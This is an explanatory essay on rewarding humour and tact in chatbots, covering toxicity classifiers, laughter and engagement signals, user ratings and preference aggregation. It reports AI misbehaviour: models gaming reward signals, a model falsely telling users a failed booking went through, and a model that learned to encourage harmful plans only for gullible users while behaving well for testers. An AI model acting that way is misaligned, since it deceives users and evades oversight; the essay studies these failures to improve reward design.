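A toxicity classifier might not distinguish between the three funeral replies. None contains a slur, a threat or an obscenity, so all of them would probably get similar low scores, even C, which insults the dead man. The penalty would then not steer the policy away from C.

The penalty would work better against Grok's football posts of March 2026, because users had asked for vulgarity and got it. But a user who wanted to mock the people killed in the Munich air disaster could ask for a witty reply instead, which the classifier might not flag.

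Models can easily be offensive without swearing. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) took 2,000 Reddit discussions, had two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, each add a reply to every one, and paid five people to judge each discussion. DialoGPT's developers had removed discussions containing offensive phrases from its training data, but the judges still found 179 of its replies offensive. Only six of these (3.35 per cent) contained anything on a list of 378 bad words and phrases. GPT-3 wrote 389 offensive replies, and about 40 per cent of them contained something on the list.

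DialoGPT was offensive less often than GPT-3, so the filtering may have helped, although the two models differ in many other ways. A developer who checked DialoGPT by looking for bad language would have missed 173 of the 179 offensive replies. A modern classifier doesn't depend on a word list, but it can also miss such replies if most of the toxic comments it was trained on were openly abusive.

### Agreeing with an offensive user

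A chatbot can do harm by agreeing with what a user has said, and this harm is hard to detect from the wording of the reply alone. Baheti and colleagues therefore also asked their judges whether each reply agreed with the comments before it. Reddit users agreed with about 42 per cent of offensive comments but only 13 per cent of inoffensive ones. The researchers suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it, so most answers come from people who like it. DialoGPT and GPT-3, which were trained on text that includes such exchanges, were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

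Training a dialogue system to use less offensive language doesn't necessarily make it agree less with offensive comments. The researchers trained DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier had rated safe, then tested it on 500 discussions that ended in an offensive comment. The share of its replies that were offensive fell from 29.6 to 16.0 per cent, but the share that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 13.8 to 18.4 per cent. When the training replies were neutral as well as safe, 9.0 per cent of the model's replies agreed and 18.2 per cent were offensive. These figures came from automatic classifiers, and the agreement classifier was not very accurate. Two human judges who assessed 250 discussions found a smaller fall in agreement for the neutral-and-safe version, from 21.2 to 17.2 per cent.

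The human judges also assessed Facebook's Blender chatbot, which had learned partly from conversations meant to teach empathy. Blender was the least offensive of the four models compared (13.6 per cent of replies), but it agreed with offensive comments the most (26.0 per cent), often with openings like "I know right?" A developer who chose the model with the fewest offensive replies would therefore have picked the one most likely to agree with offensive comments. Grieving users usually need warmth, but being warm to a user who is mocking other people doesn't help those people.

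### Letting the classifier see the conversation

The obvious fix is to give the classifier the conversation as well as the reply. Its estimate is then p(x, y), which can differ between the two funeral messages, so the proof no longer applies. Whether the estimate differs in the right direction depends on the labels and what the classifier learns from them.

Context seems to only occasionally affect whether people judge a comment toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues randomly picked 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work. One group of people labelled each comment alone, and another also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2 per cent). Nine were labelled toxic only when context was shown, and four only when it wasn't.

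However, very few of the comments were toxic. Readers who saw the context called 16 of them toxic, including nine that readers without it had not flagged. Readers who saw only the comment flagged 11, four of which the readers with context did not consider toxic. Context therefore mattered a great deal for the comments that a penalty is meant to catch. But the numbers are tiny, and because different people labelled the two versions, some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement.

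The same researchers then had people label 20,000 comments, half of them with context, and trained several classifiers on the results. They found no evidence that seeing the previous comment made a classifier more accurate. They thought this was probably because comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare to learn from.

Replies that are harmful only in context are rare, so Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected them on purpose in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. Their dataset, DiaSafety, has about 11,000 message-reply pairs. Human labellers checked that each reply was harmless by itself, so any harm comes from the combination. In one pair, a user mentions flying over Cape Verde and the bot bets that "the people there are pretty lazy".

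The researchers tried several detectors on the dataset, including Google's widely used Perspective API and an open-source model called Detoxify. They gave each detector an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsafe replies it catches.

| Detector | What it sees | F1 for unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 48.1 |
| Detoxify | Reply only | 9.9 |
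| Perspective API | Reply only | 11.5 |
| Detoxify | Message and reply | 56.9 |
| Perspective API | Message and reply | 57.7 |
| An earlier classifier made for conversations | Message and reply | 61.8 |
| Classifier trained on DiaSafety | Message and reply | 84.7 |

When given only the reply, the two general detectors missed nearly all the unsafe replies, as expected from how the researchers chose them. Adding the user's message helped, but Sun and colleagues think this was partly because some of the messages were abusive. A detector that reacts to the user's language will also penalise a good answer to an abusive message. Consistent with this, Perspective's F1 score for safe replies fell from 70.2 to 58.8 when the input included the message.

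The earlier classifier did little better than the general detectors, even though its developers had trained it on whole conversations. Sun and colleagues suggest that most unsafe replies in such training data are recognisable without the context, so a classifier can do well in training while largely ignoring it.

Training on DiaSafety worked much better, though not equally well for every kind of harm. In a separate test, the classifier also had to identify the kind of harm. Its F1 score for replies that agreed with toxic messages was 94.5 when it saw the user's message and 80.9 when it didn't. For replies that ignored a risk to the user's mental or physical health, the kind closest to a light reply to someone in distress, the scores were 77.2 and 59.2. Human labellers also agreed least on these replies, which keeps a classifier from learning a clear boundary. Their agreement was 0.24, on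 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.50 for replies that offended the user.

The most direct test keeps the words fixed and changes the situation. In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) took real remarks that people had reported as subtle insults and had GPT-3.5 invent two settings for each, one in which the remark would offend and one in which it wouldn't. For example, "That's a good girl" is harmless from a parent to a daughter but not from a male boss to an employee. The researchers tested models on the 172 remarks where all three human judges agreed about both settings.

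A model given only the remark was right exactly 50.0 per cent of the time, because it gives the same answer in both settings and each remark is offensive in only one of them. GPT-3.5, which was also given the setting, scored 55.2 per cent, and the best model the researchers trained for the task scored 71.4 per cent.

Most of the mistakes were false alarms. By calculation from the published figures, GPT-3.5 flagged nearly all the offensive cases but also about 89 per cent of the harmless ones, while the best model flagged about 54 per cent of the harmless ones. Used as a penalty, either would teach a policy to avoid a remark almost regardless of who was listening, much as a classifier without context would. The cases were also easy in one respect, since the human judges were unanimous and a short description stated who was speaking to whom, which real users seldom provide.

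These studies date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the models they tested are much smaller than the language models of 2026, so the scores are poor evidence of how well a current model would judge the same conversations. But the proof about reply-only scores applies to a classifier of any size.

### A reward that checks the context second

*Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, 2024) trains a version of BlenderBot with a reward that takes the conversation into account. The model has 90 million parameters, which is very small for a chatbot. Two detectors first check each reply alone. One, Perspective, is used mainly to catch open abuse. The other is used to catch prejudice expressed without rude words, which Perspective detects poorly (an F1 score of 0.58 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.92 on ordinary abusive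 comments). If their combined result is toxic, the reward is −1. Otherwise, a third detector, which is also given the conversation, determines whether the reward is −1 or +1.

After training, the share of toxic replies on a test set fell from 23.9 per cent to 4.9 per cent in the best of three runs. The starting figure is high because the test included prompts chosen because they provoke toxic replies, many of them from 4chan's politics board. Automatic measures of grammar and coherence stayed about the same, but the researchers report no human ratings. The toxicity figures appear to come from the detectors that set the reward, so they would exclude any toxic replies those detectors fail to flag.

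The order of the checks matters for humour. Only the third detector takes the conversation into account, and it checks only replies that the first two have passed, so context can lead to a penalty but never remove one. If a daughter makes a sweary joke about her late father and the chatbot answers in the same spirit, the first two detectors may flag the answer without taking her joke into account.

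The researchers also found that training for too long made the model less responsive to what users wrote. It fell back on a stock line, "I'm not sure what you're talking about", followed by a request to explain some word. They describe this as overfitting, but the reward also did little to discourage this, because the line is never toxic. If a user wrote that her father's funeral was tomorrow, the line would be a dreadful answer but would probably still receive the full +1.

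### False alarms on identities and dialects

Toxicity classifiers tend to wrongly flag text by or about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, drawing on earlier work by Dixon and colleagues (2018) and Sap and colleagues (2019). First, many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier that weighs words will count these words as evidence of toxicity even when a gay or Muslim person is simply describing their life. Second, many labellers don't know African-American English well and mistake ordinary sentences in it for abuse.

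Xu and colleagues measured how relying on such labels affects a language model. They used four methods to make GPT-2 less toxic, including training it further on non-toxic text and using a classifier to steer its choice of words. For three of these methods, they then calculated the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity rises when the model assigns a lower probability to a text, so an increase means the model has become worse at handling that kind of language.

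One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. With another method, whose strength the researchers could vary, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. Human judges also found that the treated models were more likely to go off topic when a prompt was in African-American English.

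A reward that uses the same classifier has the same bias, although none of the four methods used reward training and the penalty for drifting from the starting model might limit the damage. Suppose a Muslim user asks for help with her father's funeral. One reply mentions the mosque and the imam, and the classifier gives it a 40 per cent chance of being toxic. A vaguer reply that mentions neither gets 5 per cent. With w at 1 and β at 0.25, training divides the odds of the more helpful reply against the vaguer one by about four. The model learns to avoid mentioning Islam without being told to.

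Something like this happened with Zo, the Microsoft chatbot that joined in when a user belittled women's problems at work. Xu and colleagues mention a 2018 report that Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam, a religion whose members are often targets of prejudice.

The penalty harms people it is supposed to protect. Xu and colleagues expect some speakers of African-American English to switch to another dialect so that the system will work for them, or to stop using the system. Jokes are probably especially likely to be flagged, because people who joke about their own group usually name it, often use its dialect, and sometimes use a word that would be a slur from anyone else. A classifier without information about the speaker has little chance of distinguishing such a joke from an attack.

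Better labels, for instance from labellers who know more about the dialects they are judging, would reduce the false alarms but cost more. Xu and colleagues also considered training methods meant to cope with biased labels, and in 2021 judged the best of them far from perfect. Lowering the penalty would also reduce the false alarms, but it would let more real abuse through.

### When a humour detector learns from offence

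A developer who wants a chatbot to be funny without being abusive might add a second classifier that rewards humour, but that classifier may learn to associate humour with offence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *This joke is [MASK]*, trained the language model BERT to recognise humorous texts, using texts that people had marked as humorous or not and rated for offensiveness on a scale up to 5. The study covered only texts related to gender.

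For each of 50 test texts, the researchers used influence functions to estimate which training examples had most influenced the model's prediction. Influence functions approximate how the model's error on a test text would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. The ten most influential examples had a mean offence score of 1.39 for humorous test texts and 0.45 for non-humorous ones, compared with 0.64 for the whole training set. A version of the model that filled in a blank with "funny" or "normal" showed the same pattern less strongly, with means of 1.02 and 0.22.

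Li and colleagues conclude that models can rely on offence to recognise humour. The evidence fits that, but comparing the examples that help a model recognise humour with the whole training set may overstate it. If the humorous texts in the collection were more offensive than the rest, those examples would tend to be offensive even if the model didn't use the offence itself. Comparing them with other humorous texts would be fairer. The scores also varied a lot from one example to another.

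Under either explanation, a developer who adds the humour score to the reward and subtracts the toxicity score may be rewarding sexist jokes with one term and penalising them with the other. The jokes with the highest reward will then tend to be those whose sexism the toxicity classifier fails to detect.

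## Rewarding laughter, engagement and user ratings

In the cancelled caterer example, the user who has joked about a late father would probably enjoy a gentle joke in return, and the user close to panic probably wouldn't. A policy trained on their reactions could therefore learn when a joke is welcome, which it can't learn from scores based on the reply alone. Reactions are also easy to collect, because users produce them anyway. But they come only from the person in the conversation, who may be laughing at a joke that mocks someone else.

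### From a reaction to a reward

Some reactions are deliberate ratings, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. Others are implicit, such as a laugh, a long answer or a silent exit. Either way, the developer picks a function g that turns the user's reaction, u, into a number. Since users don't all react alike, training in effect rewards the average:

r(x, y) = E[ g(u) | x, y ]

E is the average over how users react to reply y in conversation x.

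Which reply earns the higher reward depends on g. Suppose g gives one point for a laugh and none otherwise. The light reply A makes 60 per cent of users laugh in context 1, where they have joked, but only 5 per cent in context 2, where they are close to panic. The formal reply B, which offers condolences, makes nobody laugh. The reward for A is much lower in context 2, as it should be, but still higher than the reward for B. To put B first in context 2, g would also have to reward thanks or relief, or penalise signs of hurt.

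### Laughter in stored conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried several such reward functions on real conversations. They put more than 40 chatbots online, stored 14,232 exchanges and trained new models on this fixed collection. This let them test a model before releasing it, and they cite what happened to Microsoft's Tay as a reason for doing so. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) did the same with about 45,000 exchanges, after removing messages that contained profanity.

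In both studies, much of the reward came from the user's next message. To measure laughter, the researchers counted strings such as "ha" and "lol". To measure sentiment, they used DeepMoji, a model trained to predict which of 64 emojis would accompany a tweet, and weighted each emoji by how positive it was.

Users could also vote individual replies up or down, and in 2020 the researchers checked 30 of these measures against the votes. Laughter and positive sentiment in the user's next message correlated with the votes, as did the similarity between the user's wording and the chatbot's, but conversation length did not. A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that they are still trying to get a sensible answer.

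Laughter is therefore a reasonable sign that a user liked a reply, but it may not make a good reward. In 2019 the researchers trained eight models, each with a single reward, and had online workers chat with them and rate them on five seven-point scales. The model rewarded for users' positive sentiment had the highest total, 15.40 out of 35, and the one rewarded for laughter had the second lowest, 12.98. When they repeated the comparison in 2020 from a different starting model, the totals were almost equal, at 14.40 and 14.28, so the first result may not apply to laughter rewards in general.

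Jaques and colleagues report that users laughed extremely rarely and voted even less often, although the instructions asked them to vote. This made training difficult, because a policy learns little from a reward that is nearly always zero.

Jaques and colleagues report that models trained to make users laugh became extremely supportive and cheerful, perhaps because people type "haha" after compliments as well as jokes. Most users would tolerate this, but someone with a funeral the next day could find constant cheerfulness hard to bear.

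The 2020 study also shows that a reaction can be a poor measure of the quality it is meant to represent. Models trained on a combination of rewards drew more laughter and positive sentiment from new users than the starting model did. Yet the workers rated the starting model higher, giving it a total of 16.03, compared with 12.18 for the best of the trained models. The researchers suspected that the trained models kept repeating a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards in the stored conversations.

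### Choosing replies by the reaction they will get

Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University had far more data. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, sent between August 2022 and January 2023, along with 3.1 million messages from its users.

The researchers trained a classifier for each signal they wanted to test. From a conversation up to and including one of BlenderBot's replies, it learned to predict things such as whether the user would respond at all, whether the response would contain at least 20 words, or whether it would be joyful and at least five words long. A separate emotion-recognition model identified joyful messages. The researchers set the five-word minimum because such models perform poorly on very short messages.

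They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies to a message and sent the one the classifier scored highest. This method, called reranking, leaves BlenderBot's weights unchanged, so it isn't reinforcement learning. But like reinforcement learning, it favours whatever the classifier scores highly, so it can expose a bad signal without the need to train a new policy.

Groups of five online workers compared each selected reply with an ordinary one from BlenderBot and chose the more sensible, engaging and friendly reply. The preference column below gives the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for bad behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time.

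| Reaction the classifier predicts | Preference over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Positive sentiment, five words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 20% |
| Joy, five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% |

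Selecting for whether users replied at all produced the most controversial messages, and the workers didn't prefer them. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages may provoke users into answering once more. A similar effect may have contributed to some of Grok's worst posts, which xAI blamed in July 2025 on an instruction to keep replies engaging.

Selecting replies that drew long answers from users got the best response from the workers, but it made unfriendly replies somewhat more common. A user's angry paragraph about a tasteless joke passes the 20-word test as easily as a happy one. Selecting for joy avoids this problem, and it halved the share of controversial replies.

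But selecting for joy did not reduce insincere replies, which rose from 20 to 22.5 per cent. The researchers count a reply as insincere if it is deceitful, not genuine or not serious about the conversation, so this is their closest measure to flippancy. With 200 replies per signal, a change that small could easily be chance, and so could the changes in unfriendliness. By a rough calculation, the fall in controversial replies under the joy signal is too large to dismiss as chance, while the rise under the any-reply signal is borderline. So there is fair evidence that selecting for joy makes a chatbot less provocative, but no evidence that it makes one less flippant.

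Pang and colleagues also worry that fewer controversial messages might mean less discussion of serious matters, such as social injustice or unfortunate everyday events. They didn't measure this, but it might happen with a bereaved user, for example. Hardly anyone answers a question about a dead parent with joy, even if they are glad that someone asked, so a policy rewarded for joyful replies would get more reward by changing the subject.

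### Predicting laughter with a model

If real laughs are too rare to learn from, a developer can have another language model estimate how likely a laugh would be. The preprint *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) describes an attempt to train good-humoured conversation this way. Two models chat about a dull office task, such as sorting a supply closet or fixing a spreadsheet. One plays a colleague who sometimes jokes, complains or teases. The other is the policy being trained, and its instructions ask only for a natural reply, without mentioning humour.

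A third model, the audience model, then continues the conversation in the colleague's place. The reward depends on the probability that the audience model's next message would begin with laughter. Larson converts the logarithm of that probability to a scale on which a probability of about one in 100 million or less scores 0 and certainty scores 1. He calls the average over the conversation "taste".

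This score was very easy to inflate. Adding "Haha!" to the end of the policy's reply made the reply no funnier, but it raised the score by an average of 6.36 nats (units of natural log probability) across 500 conversations. An increase of that size makes the predicted laugh about 580 times as likely. Larson notes that laughter might amuse real listeners too, which his tests didn't examine, but nobody would expect so large an effect.

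Removing laughter from the policy's replies before scoring them solved only part of the problem. If the colleague had laughed earlier, the audience model, which played the same colleague, was more likely to laugh again whatever the policy had just written. Larson scored the same conversations with and without the colleague's laughter. The laughter raised the policy's taste score by about 0.10 on turns that followed a laugh and made almost no difference on other turns. With real users, the policy would get extra reward for any reply to somebody who types "lol" a lot, even out of nervousness.

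Larson's remedy was to remove laughter by both speakers from the copy of the conversation that the audience model scores. "Haha!", "lol", "*laughs*" and other expressions on the removal list then had almost no effect on the score. Expressions missing from the list still raised it. Three emojis and the emoticon "xD" each added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" added about 2.

Larson added these expressions himself as a test, and his policy did not learn to exploit them. The four expressions that still worked were rare in about 150,000 of its replies, and he found no sign that it was using them to gain reward. However, the models that Jaques and colleagues trained in 2019 without a drift penalty did learn an exploit on their own. They asked a question on every turn and filled each reply to its maximum length, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?"

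Even without cheating, Larson's policy didn't learn to be much funnier. Before the final training run, he set a target of increasing taste by at least 0.015, but the run increased it by 0.0092. Two repeats with new conversations gave increases of 0.0148 and 0.0086. An increase of 0.0092 makes the predicted laugh about 18 per cent more likely, a much smaller effect than typing "Haha!" has. An overall score that also covered relevance and repetition did improve, from 0.65 to 0.74, partly because fewer conversations scored zero. No people rated the results for humour.

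Larson tried two other measures of humour and rejected both. The first was meant to recognise replies that were surprising but still made sense. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words he had randomly shuffled. The second was a model trained on people's ratings of cartoon captions. On conversations, its rankings tended to run opposite to the audience model's, so at least one of the two models was poor at identifying funny replies.

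No term in the reward dealt with offence. Besides predicted laughter, the terms covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and text between asterisks. These may be enough for conversations about a supply closet, but a cruel remark about someone in the next office would earn reward if the colleague seemed likely to laugh at it.

### Thumbs-up and susceptible users

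OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case of trouble with ratings from real users. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, then ChatGPT's default, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also believed that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

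This was a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and it released several changes together, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed. But rewarding agreeableness is worrying because users who mock other people usually want the chatbot to join in, and a policy that gets clicks by agreeing will tend to join them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied thumbs-up clicks in isolation by simulating the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another model played the users and gave Llama's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

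In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. In another set, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.

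The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. These users' background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

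Behaviour like this is hard to catch. A tester who tried 100 conversations with randomly chosen users would have about a 13 per cent chance of meeting no susceptible ones. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for toxicity and flattery than they had before training. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither was reliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

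The researchers chose how their simulated users would react, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. It contained no jokes, but it is relevant to humour because it shows a policy learning to tell from small cues which users will approve of which behaviour. A request for a vulgar roast of a rival club is a much clearer cue than a hint of gullibility. A policy trained on clicks could learn to mock the dead for users who enjoy it and offer condolences to everyone else, so most testers would see only the condolences.

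But a tactful system needs much the same ability to tell users apart. The problem in this experiment was the ratings, which rewarded the model for using that ability against users.

### People who are not in the conversation

When a joke has a victim, the victim is often absent. The user who asked Grok to offend Manchester United supporters could have laughed, typed "lol" or clicked a thumbs-up. The families of the people killed at Munich could do none of these things, because they weren't in the conversation. We can write the full value of a reply as a sum:

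V(x, y) = v_user(x, y) + Σ v_j(x, y)

Here v_user is how much the reply helps or hurts the user, and the sum adds the same quantity for every other person j the reply affects. A reward based on the user's reaction estimates only v_user. If a reply delights the user but hurts hundreds of bereaved people, the estimate can be accurate for the user and badly wrong about the reply's total effect.

Extra data doesn't correct this. A million more conversations with people who want jokes about air disasters would only give a developer a more precise estimate of how much those people enjoy the jokes. Replacing laughter with joy, sentiment or clicks wouldn't help either, since all of these come from the same person.

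The argument is weaker for private conversations. If a chatbot gives the grieving user reply C, which suggests that the caterer must have met the father, the user is the one hurt and can object. A nasty joke in a private chat may hurt nobody outside it, although the user could share a screenshot. Reactions are probably most useful for small matters of tone between the chatbot and the user, such as whether a gentle joke was welcome.

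Some users may laugh at a joke about the dead even though they disapprove of it. Most of McGraw and Warren's readers who laughed at Keith and the ashes also thought he was wrong, and counting "haha" replies would miss their disapproval. Users who ask for cruelty are also a self-selected group. Williams and colleagues point out that some people may deliberately give good ratings to harmful behaviour to encourage it.

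### Whether complaints can fill the gap

The natural remedy is to count complaints and other negative reactions as well as laughs. The best evidence on how users complain comes from Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that Stanford University entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational systems. US customers talked to it through their Alexa devices between December 2019 and June 2020. They were unpaid and used it for their own reasons, which is rare in this research.

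In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) examined 100 randomly chosen exchanges. They found at least one error in 53 of the chatbot's messages, such as ignoring the user or asking for information that the user had already given. Only eight of those 53 messages drew immediate dissatisfaction, so a developer who treated a lack of complaint as approval would have missed the other 45. According to Stanford's summary of the project, some "kind-hearted users" even took the bot's common-sense errors as a chance to educate it.

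Other users complained when the chatbot had done nothing obviously wrong. When it asked "What are you up to today?", some users answered candidly, while others asked whether it was spying on them. See and Manning conclude that privacy objections depend heavily on the user's own attitudes. They conclude much the same about messages they label "offensive", meaning obscene or abusive messages from users, not complaints of being offended. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to become abusive, even after a chatbot message with no errors. An angry reaction may therefore have little to do with the chatbot's last message.

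Rewarding positive sentiment has a related weakness. See and Manning considered doing so but decided against it, partly because people sometimes can't avoid expressing negative emotions, and partly because the classifiers don't separate feelings about the conversation from feelings about anything else. If a chatbot responds well to a woman whose father has died, her next message may still express grief.

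Negative reactions still carried some useful information. See and Manning trained a model on several hundred thousand exchanges to predict whether a message would lead to dissatisfaction, and used it to choose, from 20 candidate replies, the one least likely to do so. In a blind comparison, an evaluator preferred the model's choice in 46.3 per cent of cases and a randomly picked candidate in 35.6 per cent. However, across conversations, the model's predictions depended more on whether the user was already dissatisfied than on whether the chatbot had made a mistake.

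It had also learned that positive questions such as "Did you have fun?" lead to less dissatisfaction than "What happened?" This may be partly because the chatbot often repeated "What happened?" when a user's answer was unclear or negative. But someone who has just mentioned a death may badly want to be asked that question, and a policy trained to minimise complaints would learn to ask it less.

Pang and colleagues had even less success predicting negative reactions. They trained a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would express anger or disgust, but abandoned it because it was right only about 55 per cent of the time. If a classifier can't predict which replies will upset people, a reward based on its predictions can't train a policy to avoid those replies. Today's larger models might predict these reactions more accurately.

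Even with better predictions, the developer would have to decide how much a complaint should count. Suppose that of every 100 users who ask for a cruel joke about a disaster, 99 laugh and one complains. Each laugh adds one point, and a polite refusal scores zero. For the joke to score no better than the refusal, the complaint must subtract at least 99 points. Now suppose the chatbot makes a gentle joke about death to 100 ordinary users, and 98 laugh while two complain. If each complaint subtracts 99 points, the average reward is −1. Training would discourage the gentle joke more than the cruel one, because the cruel joke went to people who had asked for it.

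The complaints in this example all come from users. Even See and Manning's list of errors counts an insult to someone else only if it might offend the user. When replies are public, other people can complain too, as the two football clubs did about Grok, and a developer could use their complaints in training. But the clubs complained after the posts had spread, and they are large organisations with press offices. A family might never see a post about their dead son, or might not know where to report it.

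Developers could also try to predict how the people a joke is about would react. Larson's audience model responds as the colleague in the conversation, and a developer could have a similar model respond as a relative of someone who died at Munich. None of these studies tried that, and the simulated relative might be as easy to fool as the simulated audience. The more established approach is to pay people to judge replies, including replies in conversations they took no part in.

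## Learning from people's comparisons of replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to read conversations and choose the better of two replies, then train the chatbot to write the kind of reply these people chose. A rater who reads the whole conversation can notice that a user is close to panic, or that a joke would hurt a family if they saw it, though they never will. But raters disagree about jokes, and the usual way of combining their choices counts how many people prefer a reply and largely ignores how much it matters to them.

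### From choices to a reward

The procedure has four steps:

1. The current model writes two replies to the same conversation, x.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which reads a conversation and a reply and outputs a number. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
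4. The developer uses that number as the reward, r(x, y), and trains the policy to increase it, usually with the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In step 3, the Bradley–Terry formula connects the numbers with the choices. For a joke J and a plain reply P, it is:

Pr(J preferred to P) = 1 / (1 + exp( −[ r(x, J) − r(x, P) ] ))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. It predicts that 73 per cent will choose the higher-scoring reply when the gap is one point, and 95 per cent when the gap is three points.

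In the cancelled caterer example, the developer wanted the gentle joke A to score one point above the stiff condolence B and three points above C, the insult to the dead man. Comparisons would produce those gaps if 73 per cent of raters preferred A to B and 95 per cent preferred A to C. But raters can agree just as widely about trivial things. If 95 per cent prefer a correctly spelled condolence to the same condolence with a typing error, the error also lowers the score by three points. The gap mostly reflects how consistently people choose one reply over another, not how much harm the wrong reply would do.

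### Seventy pleased and thirty hurt

Suppose 100 raters compare a joke about a recent flood with a plain reply. Seventy find the joke slightly better, which we can write as +1 each. The other 30 are hurt by it, at −5 each. Seventy raters therefore choose the joke, and the fitted gap is:

r(x, J) − r(x, P) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The average effect of the joke on the same raters is:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

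With β at 0.5, the best policy under the fitted reward multiplies the odds of the joke by about 5.4, while the best policy under a reward equal to the average effect would divide them by about 5. The fitted reward would be the same whether the 30 had been mildly bored or had cried all evening, because a rater's choice doesn't record how strongly the rater reacted.

The figure of −0.8 assumes that we can measure hurt, and that one person's five points of hurt outweigh one point of pleasure for each of four others. Neither assumption is obvious, but the conclusion doesn't need exact numbers. The joke does more harm than good whenever the hurt per person is more than about 2.3 times the pleasure per person (70 divided by 30). Below that, the majority's choice is also the better one on average.

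Ratings would capture some of the information that choices leave out. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a number from 1 to 100. They wanted to measure how strongly people preferred a reply, and they note that ratings can be turned into rankings but not the other way round. They also acknowledge that sliders demand more thought, which adds noise, and that ratings are harder to compare between people, since one person may give a 20 and another a 50 to replies they think equally good.

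### What the reward model can't see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be who the rater is, the date, or the rater's instructions.

Recent bereavement probably affects which reply a rater prefers. Suppose 70 of the 100 raters choose the joke, but only four of the 25 who have recently lost someone do, compared with 66 of the other 75. If the data don't record who is bereaved, the reward model learns a single blended preference that fits neither group.

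| Raters | Chose the joke | Fitted gap | Effect on the odds of the joke (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, bereavement not recorded | 70 of 100 | +0.85 | Multiplied by 5.4 |
| Bereaved | 4 of 25 | −1.66 | Divided by 28 |
| Not bereaved | 66 of 75 | +1.99 | Multiplied by 54 |

When the model can see the missing fact, it can learn two answers instead of one. The chatbot then needs to know the same fact about its user. The user whose caterer has cancelled mentions her father's funeral, but someone who asks for a joke about plane crashes may not mention that her sister died in one.

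Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example that doesn't involve jokes. A company trains a chatbot for university applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users' conversations get slightly better, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford university.

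The researchers proved that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair appearing equally often, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

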